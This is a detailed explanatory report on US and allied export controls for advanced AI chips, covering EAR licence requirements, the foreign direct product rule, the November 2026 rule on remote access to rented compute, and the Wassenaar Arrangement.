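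The EAR also require a licence if the exporter has "knowledge" that an item will be put to a use connected with weapons of mass destruction or to certain military and intelligence uses. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of such use. BIS can infer it from an exporter's deliberate disregard of the facts, so exporters can't protect themselves by declining to ask.

For H100s shipped in December 2026, and leaving the data-centre control aside, the checks produce these results:

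| Recipient | Licence needed? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| British company in the United Kingdom | No | None |
| Egyptian company in Egypt | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Singapore company in Malaysia | Yes | Case by case |
| American company in Malaysia | No, if the exporter files monthly reports | None |
| Chinese company in Shanghai, shipped from the United States | Yes | Case by case on certain conditions, otherwise a presumption of denial |
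| Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany | Yes | Presumption of denial |

Under the last two rows, a Chinese company may have a better chance of receiving H100s in Shanghai than in Frankfurt, because the January 2026 rule, as worded, opened case-by-case review only to end users located in China or Macau. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the policy after November as also covering entities headquartered there. An exporter who wants to rely on that reading should ask BIS first.

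BIS may start with a presumption that it will approve or deny an application, but it can still decide the other way. Under case-by-case review, it starts with no presumption.

### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals that BIS considers a risk to American national security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on it. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

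Suppliers need a licence to provide a listed company with the items specified in its entry, which are usually all items subject to the EAR. These can include an ordinary office computer that any other company in the same city could buy without a licence. Although people often call the list a blacklist, listing does not make trade with a company illegal. However, licence applications usually face a presumption of denial, so the effect is often close to a ban.

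The list affects chip designers as well as buyers. In October 2023, BIS added 13 entities involved in AI chip development. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) notes that the accompanying rules stopped foundries anywhere from sending chips to listed parties. A listed designer without its own plant may therefore lose access to the factories that make its chips. BIS added another 140 entries in December 2024.

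The main weakness of any list of names is that companies can set up new subsidiaries that aren't on it. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its end-user controls to affiliates of certain listed entities. It then suspended the extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, unless BIS prolonged the suspension (BIS, 2025). An exporter dealing with an unlisted subsidiary therefore has to check whether the suspension is still in force before shipping.

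### How a chip made in Taiwan comes under American law

All of these checks apply only to chips that are subject to the EAR. The EAR cover anything shipped from the United States and American-made goods anywhere. The foreign direct product rule can extend them to an item made entirely abroad with no American parts, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains.

Suppose a British company designs an AI chip with a TPP of 10,000. TSMC fabricates it in Taiwan, another Taiwanese company packages it, and an Egyptian company buys it. BIS would analyse the sale as follows:

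1. **The product.** The chip's TPP is above 4,800, so it falls under 3A090.a.
2. **The American link.** The British designers probably used American design software. TSMC also relies on production equipment that incorporates American technology. Either link can be enough, if the software, technology or equipment is of a kind that the rule specifies.
3. **The reach of the rule.** For advanced computing items, the rule now applies to any destination in the world. The chip is therefore subject to the EAR from the moment it leaves the production line.
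4. **The licence.** Egypt is in group D:4, so the seller needs a licence, with a presumption of approval. If the buyer were German, no destination licence would be necessary.

The third and fourth steps are easy to confuse. If a chip is subject to the EAR, American rules apply to it, but whether the seller needs a licence still depends on the ordinary checks. The chip remains subject to the EAR after someone resells it or builds it into a foreign-made board or server (National Law Review, 2026).

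Other versions of the rule cover other goods. In December 2024, BIS extended it to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American integrated circuit, if they are bound for certain destinations or listed factories. The same package also controlled high-bandwidth memory under entry 3A090.c, which mattered most to South Korean manufacturers.

The foreign direct product rule gives the United States much of its power over chips, because chipmakers depend on American tools at several steps of production. A foundry that replaced all of these tools would fall outside the rule, but no foundry that makes the most advanced chips has done so. Whether international law permits a state to claim authority this way is disputed.

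### From October 2022 to the Diffusion Rule

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, set limits on a chip's processing performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly, so it could be sold to China without a licence.

In October 2023, BIS removed the connection speed from the test and added performance density. The A800 has a TPP of about 5,000, so the new test covered it. BIS also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, including some in the Middle East and Central Asia, and to companies headquartered in D:5 countries wherever they operate (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions*, 2023). Outside the D:5 group and Macau, BIS reviewed applications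 with a presumption of approval. It mainly wanted to see who was buying, since chips could reach China through third countries.

Nvidia again designed a chip to fit the limits. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 and a performance density of about 2.9, slightly below the relevant thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. Its memory is still fast enough to make the chip useful for running AI models. In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. BIS can impose such a requirement by letter without changing the general thresholds, so a chip that falls outside 3A090 may still be controlled.

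The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further, requiring a licence to export advanced chips to any destination, with exceptions for favoured countries and companies. It put close allies in the top tier, embargoed countries in the bottom tier, and most countries in between. Many countries in this middle group would have had a national allocation of about 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. The rule also created entry 4E091, which controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced AI models.

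The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but JD Supra (2025) notes that exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. BIS announced two days before that deadline that it would not enforce the rule.

The Diffusion Rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months after this announcement, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The announcement has led some writers to date the rescission wrongly. National Law Review's account of the November 2026 rule, for example, dates it to 2025.

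The difference mattered because the Diffusion Rule had moved part of the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies from one section of the EAR to another. Exporters could reasonably ask whether BIS had also stopped enforcing that part, and BIS had to issue guidance saying that the requirement still applied. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says it was generally unclear during this period which elements of the Diffusion Rule remained valid.

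The November rule removed the country tiers, the control on model weights and several licence exceptions. It kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items.

### Selling the H200 to China

In January 2026, BIS introduced case-by-case review for exports of some chips to China but kept the licence requirement. Chips qualify for this review if they have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with the same TPP as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X also narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

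The policy covers only chips that were already commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an applicant must also meet a long list of conditions:

- **Volume.** The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s, Nvidia could send up to 300,000 to China, including any it had already sent.
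- **Supply.** Exports may not delay orders from American customers for any of the applicant's advanced chips, or divert foundry capacity from production for them.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must confirm the chips' specifications on American territory before export. It can test a sample from each batch and may have no financial interest in the sale.
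- **Customer checks.** The recipient must screen its own customers and keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must give BIS a list of intended remote users connected with China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- **End use.** The chips may not go to military or military-intelligence users, or to weapons programmes.

A recipient that rents out the chips also needs BIS's authorisation to transfer model weights trained on them to an undisclosed end user. BIS was therefore regulating rented compute through licence conditions ten months before it wrote a general control on remote access.

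The volume and supply conditions protect American customers. BIS presents the whole rule as a national security measure, arguing that American leadership in AI is itself a security benefit. That idea of security is much broader than keeping chips away from a foreign army, and it may be harder to defend under trade law's security exception.

The 25% tariff often listed with these conditions is an import duty separate from the licensing rule, but the two work together. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the new policy covers only exports from the United States, so a direct shipment from Taiwan to Shenzhen would still face a presumption of denial. To avoid that presumption, the chips must first enter the United States, where the laboratory tests them and the importer pays the tariff. Chips imported for American data centres are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on chips going elsewhere. Such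 a charge is subject to separate tests under WTO law.

BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year. It introduced the change without consulting the public, as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows. It could use the same power to restore the presumption of denial overnight, so a Chinese company that plans a data centre around the H200 cannot be sure it will be able to buy more of the chips later.

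### Five new destinations and an old one

The November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS sees an unacceptable risk that chips sent there will be diverted, especially to China. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Shipments already on their way when the rule appeared did not need a new licence if they arrived within 30 days.

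BIS reviews these applications case by case. It considers American security and foreign policy interests, the effectiveness of the destination's export controls and the destination government's cooperation on enforcement. A Malaysian company's chances of approval depend partly on what its government does. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the American control system. The rule puts pressure on governments as well as companies, although it formally binds only those who export, re-export or transfer the goods.

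The licence requirement does not apply when the final recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. The exporter must instead file monthly reports that identify the parties and their ultimate parents and give the chips' destination, model, quantity and TPP. The Singapore company in the running example needs a licence for its 1,000 H100s, but if Microsoft built a data centre next door, its supplier would only need to file the reports.

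This exemption could matter a great deal commercially, because American companies already account for a large share of foreign data-centre investment. One security argument for it is that BIS can supervise an American parent more easily than a foreign one. But foreign customers can also use the chips in an American company's data centre. BIS addresses that risk through the separate data-centre control, which also applies to American operators.

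The licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates predates the rule, although Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports it as new. The UAE had been on the list since October 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security names only the five other countries as additions.

The confusion about the UAE probably comes from July 2026, when BIS moved the country into the trusted group A:5. That would normally have ended the licence requirement for advanced chips, but Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* shows that BIS deliberately kept it. The November rule restored the older system of country groups, which exempts A:5, so BIS had to name the UAE separately to preserve the requirement. Legal 500 likewise describes the UAE's treatment as carried over from July.

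The UAE's position is still better than Malaysia's. Licence applications have a presumption of approval, and approved recipients need no licence. These recipients include Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The Emirati AI company G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are also approved, but Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* notes that their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts.

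### Chip fabricators and packagers

Foundries have particular difficulty classifying chips because they make dies to other companies' designs and may not know how many dies will go into one package or what the finished product will do. A customer could describe part of an AI chip as something harmless.

Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required fabricators and packagers to presume that certain advanced logic chips are 3A090.a data-centre chips. They can overcome this presumption if BIS has approved the designer or the designer counts as authorised, or if either the fabricator or an approved packager confirms that the finished chip has fewer transistors than a set limit. That limit started at 30 billion, while an H100 has about 80 billion.

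The November 2026 rule removes the two transistor-count options for designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five newly listed countries. For these companies, BIS now generally relies on the designer's status rather than on a factory's statements about the chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves chip designers individually. Authorised status is a temporary alternative for designers from Taiwan and from countries in groups A:1 and A:5. In April 2026, BIS extended the deadline for approval applications to 31 December 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). After that date, applicants may count as authorised for 180 days. If a designer misses the deadline, its foundry could have to treat even a modest chip as controlled.

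The rule also requires fabricators and packagers to obtain a licence, whatever the destination, for 3A090.a chips made for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers, for example, cannot qualify as authorised. Unless BIS has approved an Israeli designer by name, TSMC would need an American licence to send that designer's AI chips from Taiwan to a customer in Germany. Yet an Israeli company can receive H100s without a destination licence, because Israel belongs to the trusted group A:6.

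## When renting compute needs a licence

An exporter needs a licence to send H100 chips to Malaysia because they are goods crossing a border. Once a Singapore company has installed the chips there, it can rent their computing power to a customer in China without shipping anything. Until November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforced no rule written specifically for such rentals.

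### Exports, transfers and rentals

Under the EAR, exporting an item means sending it out of the United States, and re-exporting it means sending it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. The Singapore company would make such a transfer if it sold its H100s to a neighbouring data centre, which would change the end user, or if it kept the chips but switched them from weather forecasting to missile design, which would change the end use.

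Renting out compute doesn't obviously fit any of these categories, because the operator keeps the chips. Trade law treats it as a service.

BIS long took a similar view. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider does not send the user any commodity, software or technology. A supplier still needed any licence required to ship the chips to the data centre.

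### The majority user under section 744.23

The 2023 licence requirement in section 744.23 of the EAR applies when a supplier provides advanced chips "for" a restricted-country company, meaning one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The obvious case is a delivery to the company itself. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement covers such companies' foreign subsidiaries, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports.

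In the preamble to its November 2026 rule, BIS reads "for" much more broadly. It says a supplier also needs a licence if the restricted-country company buys the chips directly or indirectly, or remotely uses more than 50% of a data centre's total compute. According to Holland & Knight, BIS maintains that the requirement was never limited to companies that receive the chips, and advises violators to disclose their violations voluntarily.

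This test depends on the customer's share of the data centre, and BIS mentions no minimum amount of compute. A Chinese company that rents 100 of a small data centre's 150 H100s is the majority user, even though those 100 chips supply only about 1.6 million TPP. If it rented 700 of a larger data centre's 2,000 chips, its share would be 35% and this test would not apply.

BIS's claim that the 2023 rule always covered rentals is weak. The rule did not expressly say so, as National Law Review notes, and BIS's advisory opinions suggested that it did not cover them. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments contestable. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules arguably did not prevent remote access.

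Even supporters of the new rule seem to have understood the old one this way. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the change in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), and a loophole is normally something the law allows. What the old rule meant matters for past rentals, because American courts can set aside a penalty if the agency did not give fair notice of how it read the rule.

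### What section 744.24 requires

Section 744.24 took effect on 19 November 2026. It can apply even when the customer uses only a small part of a large data centre. Formally, it regulates the chips rather than the sale of computing power, and it requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer them in-country under these conditions:

1. **Covered items.** The section applies to the advanced chips and computers in entries 3A090 and 4A090, related ".z" servers, and associated software and technology. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory under entry 3A090.c.
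2. **A foreign data centre.** The data centre can be in any foreign country, including a close American ally, whoever operates it.
3. **Restricted-country customers.** The data centre provides computing power to or for restricted-country companies, directly or indirectly.
4. **More than 12 million aggregate TPP.** Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual TPP figures. The total can come from one data centre or from several linked ones.
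5. **Knowledge.** The person sending or transferring the chips knows at the time, in the EAR's broad sense of the word, that the data centre is providing this access or will do so.

BIS reviews applications case by case, and its usual licence exceptions are not available.

Section 744.24 does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company could therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering it, while the same rental in Malaysia would need a licence. American authorities can supervise a data centre in Virginia more easily, but the Chinese company could train the same model in either place.

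National Law Review calculated how much hardware it takes to exceed the threshold:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a customer to receive 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, more than twice as much.

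TPP measures a chip's speed, so the threshold appears to limit how much computing power a customer can use at once, regardless of how long the rental lasts. On that reading, renting 1,000 H100s for one month exceeds the threshold but renting 700 for two years does not, even though the longer rental allows more than sixteen times as many calculations.

### Customer checks and presumed knowledge

BIS expects a chip supplier to find out how a data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Holland & Knight thinks this broadens the idea of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership.

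If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use. The supplier can rebut this only by resolving the doubt before going ahead. Without this presumption, a data centre could protect its suppliers by keeping its customer list secret.

When the supplier ships chips without a licence, it must also tell the recipient that switching them to a restricted use later will need BIS's authorisation, as National Law Review explains. If the Singapore company installs H100s for Malaysian banks and later rents 1,000 of them to the Chinese company, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer. The Singapore company itself needs the licence, even if it had no part in the original export.

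### Existing rentals and recommender systems

Data centres that were already supplying a "significant volume" of compute to restricted-country companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect it to cover anything above 12 million TPP.

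The legal basis for this deadline is unclear. If nobody ships a chip and the customer stays the same, there is no obvious export or transfer to license, and WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition a licence would lift. The stated penalty for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions". BIS could impose these by blocking the operator's next order of chips, which would badly hurt a growing data centre.

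The section does not apply to compute used only for a commercial recommender system, which ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. The supplier must still report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it made. A Chinese online shop could use 1,000 rented H100s to decide which shoes to show each visitor. If it also used them to write product descriptions, it would lose the exception, because a qualifying system can't generate new content.

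Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found an apparent contradiction in the rule. The operative text exempts these systems, but the preamble says that data centres serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. The operative text should normally prevail, but an operator would be wise to ask BIS before relying on the exemption.

### From 1,000 chips to 750

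The Chinese company's 1,000 H100s supply about 15.8 million TPP (1,000 × 15,832), so the rental needs a licence under section 744.24. If the Singapore company is still buying the chips for this customer, a supplier that knows of the plan must obtain the licence before shipping. If the chips are already in Malaysia and the rental is new, the Singapore company must obtain the licence.

With 750 H100s, the total is about 11.9 million TPP, and section 744.24 does not require a licence. The rental could still run into other controls:

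- **The Malaysian destination licence.** A supplier needs this licence to ship any number of H100s to the Singapore company.
- **The majority-user test.** If the data centre has 1,400 H100s in total, the Chinese company uses about 54% of its compute. BIS would then apply section 744.23.
- **A notice from BIS.** BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for specified items because they pose an unacceptable risk of restricted use.

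The 750-chip rental needs no licence if the chips are already lawfully in Malaysia, the Chinese company uses no more than half the data centre's compute, and BIS has issued no such notice.

Suppose the Chinese company rents 500 H100s at each of two Malaysian data centres. Each site supplies about 7.9 million TPP. BIS adds the two figures together if a physical or digital network lets the sites share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A training run spread across both sites would be a clear example. BIS probably wouldn't combine two data centres that have internet connections but run separate work, because they don't operate as one.

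If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same data centre, the rule does not clearly settle whether the operator must combine them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. BIS's summary refers to "companies" in the plural, which favours adding them together, while Katten advises operators to track compute for each customer group. An operator who wanted to avoid a dispute would track both the combined total and the amount each group rents.

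A Singapore AI developer acts as an intermediary, renting the 1,000 H100s to train a model for the Chinese company. The rental still needs a licence if the relevant supplier or operator knows about the arrangement. According to the preamble, "for" covers a customer that trains or helps train models for a restricted-country company, or provides models to it.

The last part of that list could apply very broadly. Suppose the Singapore developer trains a model for general sale and one of its many customers is Chinese. The developer is then providing a model to a restricted-country company, but it isn't clear how much of the data centre's compute counts as being for that customer. If all of it counts, one Chinese customer could make the whole rental subject to the rule. A narrower reading would count only the compute that serves the Chinese customer, which seems closer to the idea of providing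 access to computing power.

If the 1,000 chips were equally powerful but not subject to the EAR, neither section would require a licence. Few advanced chips are outside the EAR, because of the foreign direct product rule.

Assembling the H100s into a Malaysian-made server would not avoid the licence requirement either. The *de minimis* rules in the EAR normally exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small proportion of controlled American content. Section 744.24 removes this exemption for covered chips when the person re-exporting or transferring the server knows about the restricted use.

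### Whether BIS has the power

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of commodities, software and technology. WilmerHale argues that the November rule appears to go further, because it also regulates a service that non-American companies provide.

BIS's own conduct supports the objection. It advised that computing capacity was outside the EAR, then later advocated the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its statutory authority to foreign adversaries' remote use of technologies such as AI chips. BIS would have had less reason to want the bill if it already had that authority. The bill attracted some support from both parties but has not become law.

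Another argument rests on the existing Act, which lets BIS control certain activities as well as items, but only when American persons carry them out and only for particular purposes, such as nuclear weapons and missiles. Congress evidently knew how to authorise controls on activities, but it did not include commercial cloud computing by foreign companies.

BIS answers that it is still regulating the chips. It says that a change from a permitted end use to a prohibited one is an in-country transfer, which the Act defines as a change in end use or end user. BIS also sets out its powers in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which prolonged the suspension of its controls on listed companies' affiliates until 10 January 2027. These powers include restricting transfers to end uses that threaten national security and taking other lawful action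 necessary to carry out the Act.

This answer is convincing for new shipments. If BIS can refuse an export because the buyer will use the chips for missiles, it can presumably refuse one because the buyer will use them to serve Chinese AI developers. The advisory opinions do not contradict this, because they concerned the rental service and left hardware controls in place.

BIS has a harder case when the chips are already in the data centre. It must show that taking on a Chinese customer changes the chips' end use, even though the operator still rents out the same machines to run other people's calculations. BIS can argue that training a model for a company from a restricted country is a different use from training one for a bank. But if every change of customer were a change of end use, the Act's power over transfers would become a general power over cloud services, much broader than any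 BIS claimed before. The 90-day requirement is even harder to defend, because an existing rental may involve no change at all.

The Remote Access Security Act is best understood as evidence that BIS knew its authority over rented compute was uncertain. The bill does not settle whether BIS has that authority, because an agency can support a bill to remove legal doubt even when it thinks it already has the power, and Congress can fail to pass a bill for many reasons.

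According to BIS's press release (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. Their involvement does not expand BIS's powers under the Act.

A company would struggle to get these arguments before a judge, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's work from the ordinary statute on judicial review of federal agencies. The company would probably have to argue that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, or raise these arguments as a defence if BIS tried to penalise it.

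### After publication and outside the United States

No lawsuit against the rule had been widely reported by early December 2026. On 3 December, Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney still described the rule as BIS had originally issued it. BIS made it an interim final rule, so it applies during the public comment period. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives 18 January 2027 as the comment deadline, while Morrison Foerster gives 19 January, probably because the sixtieth day of the period, 18 January, is a federal holiday.

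Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the 12 million TPP threshold and the method for adding up linked data centres. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that President Trump has spoken about limiting the data centres that American companies run abroad, but it is unclear whether this will become policy.

In Malaysia, by contrast, the trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their imports of graphics processing units and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This would give the government a better idea of how many chips are in the country, but these figures alone would not show who is renting them.

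The European Union already restricts rented compute in its sanctions on Russia. A package adopted in October 2025 bans EU operators from providing high-performance computing services to Russian recipients, including the government. Because the ban covers the service itself, nobody has to prove that a chip's end use changed, and the ban applies whether or not the hardware contains American technology. It would not stop a European data centre from renting H100s to a Chinese company, but the operator would still have to consider section 744.24.

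## Coordination and bargains between governments

American export controls achieve less if other governments let their companies sell comparable chips or the machines that make them. The United States has therefore pressed other governments to adopt matching controls, at first through an international arrangement and more recently through deals that also involve tariffs and investment. China has used its minerals to bargain for fewer American controls.

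### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Although CoCom was informal, a member generally needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item to a communist country.

CoCom's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, an overview by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The Cold War had ended, and governments wanted to make it easier for Russia to buy high technology. They agreed on the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 1995, with Russia as a founding member. It had 33 founding states and now has 42 members, according to *General Debate Statement* by Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat.

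The members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, the United Kingdom and every EU country except Cyprus. China, Taiwan and Israel are not members, nor are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the five countries that BIS added to its licence requirement in November 2026.

Wassenaar's lists of arms and dual-use items are soft law, and every entry requires consensus among the members. Unlike in CoCom, no member can block another's sale. If the Netherlands refuses to export a sensitive item, it informs the other members. Japan may still approve an essentially identical sale, but it should then tell the group.

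The founding document, the Initial Elements of 1996, adds that the arrangement is not directed against any state and should not impede genuine civilian trade. A member could easily reconcile these terms with refusing chips to a Chinese military laboratory, but less easily with refusing them to a Chinese online shop. However, each government decides on its own licences, so a Chinese buyer cannot appeal a refusal to Wassenaar.

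Many governments outside the arrangement copy its lists, so the lists influence trade well beyond the 42 members. Molnár calls the lists a global standard and a public good.

### Which chips and computers the list covers

The current dual-use list came out on 5 December 2025, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), a University of Liège bulletin on export controls. None of its entries matches the American AI-chip entries, which use total processing performance (TPP). Wassenaar's main entry for computers uses an older measure called adjusted peak performance (APP):

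APP = the sum, for all processors, of weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, a type of supercomputer processor, and 0.3 for all other processors. The entry covers digital computers with an APP above 70.

Scientific simulations often need 64-bit precision, whereas AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. An H100 performs about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so its APP is about 20 at the lower weight. A server with eight H100s scores about 160, so the Wassenaar entry covers it. Nvidia's newer B300 has more than three times the H100's TPP but performs only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations a second. A server with eight B300s scores about 3, so the entry does not cover it, even though it is the more powerful AI server.

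Another entry covers "neural network integrated circuits" and sets no minimum performance. The UN's North Korea list uses the same words, and it is unclear in both whether a general parallel processor such as the H100 qualifies. Governments don't seem to rely on this entry for AI chips, since the United States and the EU would have had little reason to write new entries based on TPP if they thought the old one already covered those chips.

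The list does better on chipmaking machines, though it also leaves a large gap. It covers lithography machines whose light has a wavelength below 193 nanometres, which includes ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. It also covers machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, according to this formula:

Smallest feature = wavelength × 0.35 ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. ASML's best immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so the formula gives about 50 nanometres (193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35). These machines fall just outside the entry. But chipmakers can print much finer patterns than the formula suggests by exposing the same layer several times.

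### Russia's veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, so any member can block an addition to its control lists. Akin Gump's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* says that Russia has consistently vetoed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) more cautiously says that the export-control regimes made few changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour made it difficult to reach agreement. Wassenaar's deliberations are confidential, so outsiders can't easily check which proposals Russia blocked.

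The arrangement still works in part. SIPRI notes that the regimes still managed incremental updates to their lists. At the most recent Wassenaar plenary, held in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025, members updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed controls on some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance.

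The statement mentions neither AI chips nor chipmaking equipment. Russia has a strong reason to oppose new controls on technology that Western governments already refuse to sell it, though it may have little reason to oppose a clearer definition of a laser. The next plenary, which marks the arrangement's 30th anniversary, is due in Vienna in December 2026.

The other members can't easily solve this problem by removing Russia, because the arrangement has no expulsion procedure and decides by consensus. New members also need Russia's agreement. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* reports that Russia has kept Montenegro out, though the Russian embassy did not answer questions about it.

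### Separate lists among allies

Several governments have added controls without waiting for agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Most began with chipmaking equipment or technology rather than finished AI chips, because the United States designs most of the chips and its allies make much of the equipment.

| Government | Main measure beyond the Wassenaar list | AI chips or equipment? |
|---|---|---|
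| Netherlands | National rules from September 2023, tightened in 2024 and 2025, on immersion lithography and other production tools | Equipment; the EU list covers AI chips |
| Japan | Licences from July 2023 for 23 types of chipmaking equipment | Equipment |
| United Kingdom | Additions in April 2024 on quantum computers, chips for very low temperatures, some inspection equipment and the technology behind the newest transistors | Some equipment and technology |
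| EU | Additions in November 2025 and November 2026 | Both |
| South Korea | Approval or notification for exports of "national core technologies", including memory-chip technology | Mainly technology |
| Taiwan | Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC added to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025 | Both, if the item is on Taiwan's control list |

The Dutch rules cover immersion lithography machines that fall just outside Wassenaar's formula. The Dutch and Japanese rules apply to exports generally and do not name China, but officials can treat Chinese customers differently when deciding on licences.

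The United States rewards governments whose export controls it considers adequate. When BIS claimed control over more foreign chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted machines exported from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that met this standard. A Dutch manufacturer would deal with Dutch officials instead of American ones. South Korea and Taiwan did not receive the exemption.

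The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended the EU's export controls as "effective" and insisted there was "no leakage", as a US bill threatened restrictions that could affect ASML. The EU therefore opposes American pressure over chipmaking equipment, even though it recently expanded its own control list for that technology.

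### How the EU added AI chips without Russia

The EU has one dual-use list for all its members, but national authorities grant the licences. Before the EU acted on AI chips, individual members could use national lists. A member can also require a licence for an item on another member's list, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. This stops an exporter from moving a sale to a neighbouring country, but only if that country chooses to use the power.

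National laws also differ on unlisted items. Under measures published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), exporters in Luxembourg and Hungary need a licence if they have grounds to suspect that an item may serve certain weapons-related or military purposes. The common EU rule requires exporters to notify the authorities only if they are aware of such a purpose.

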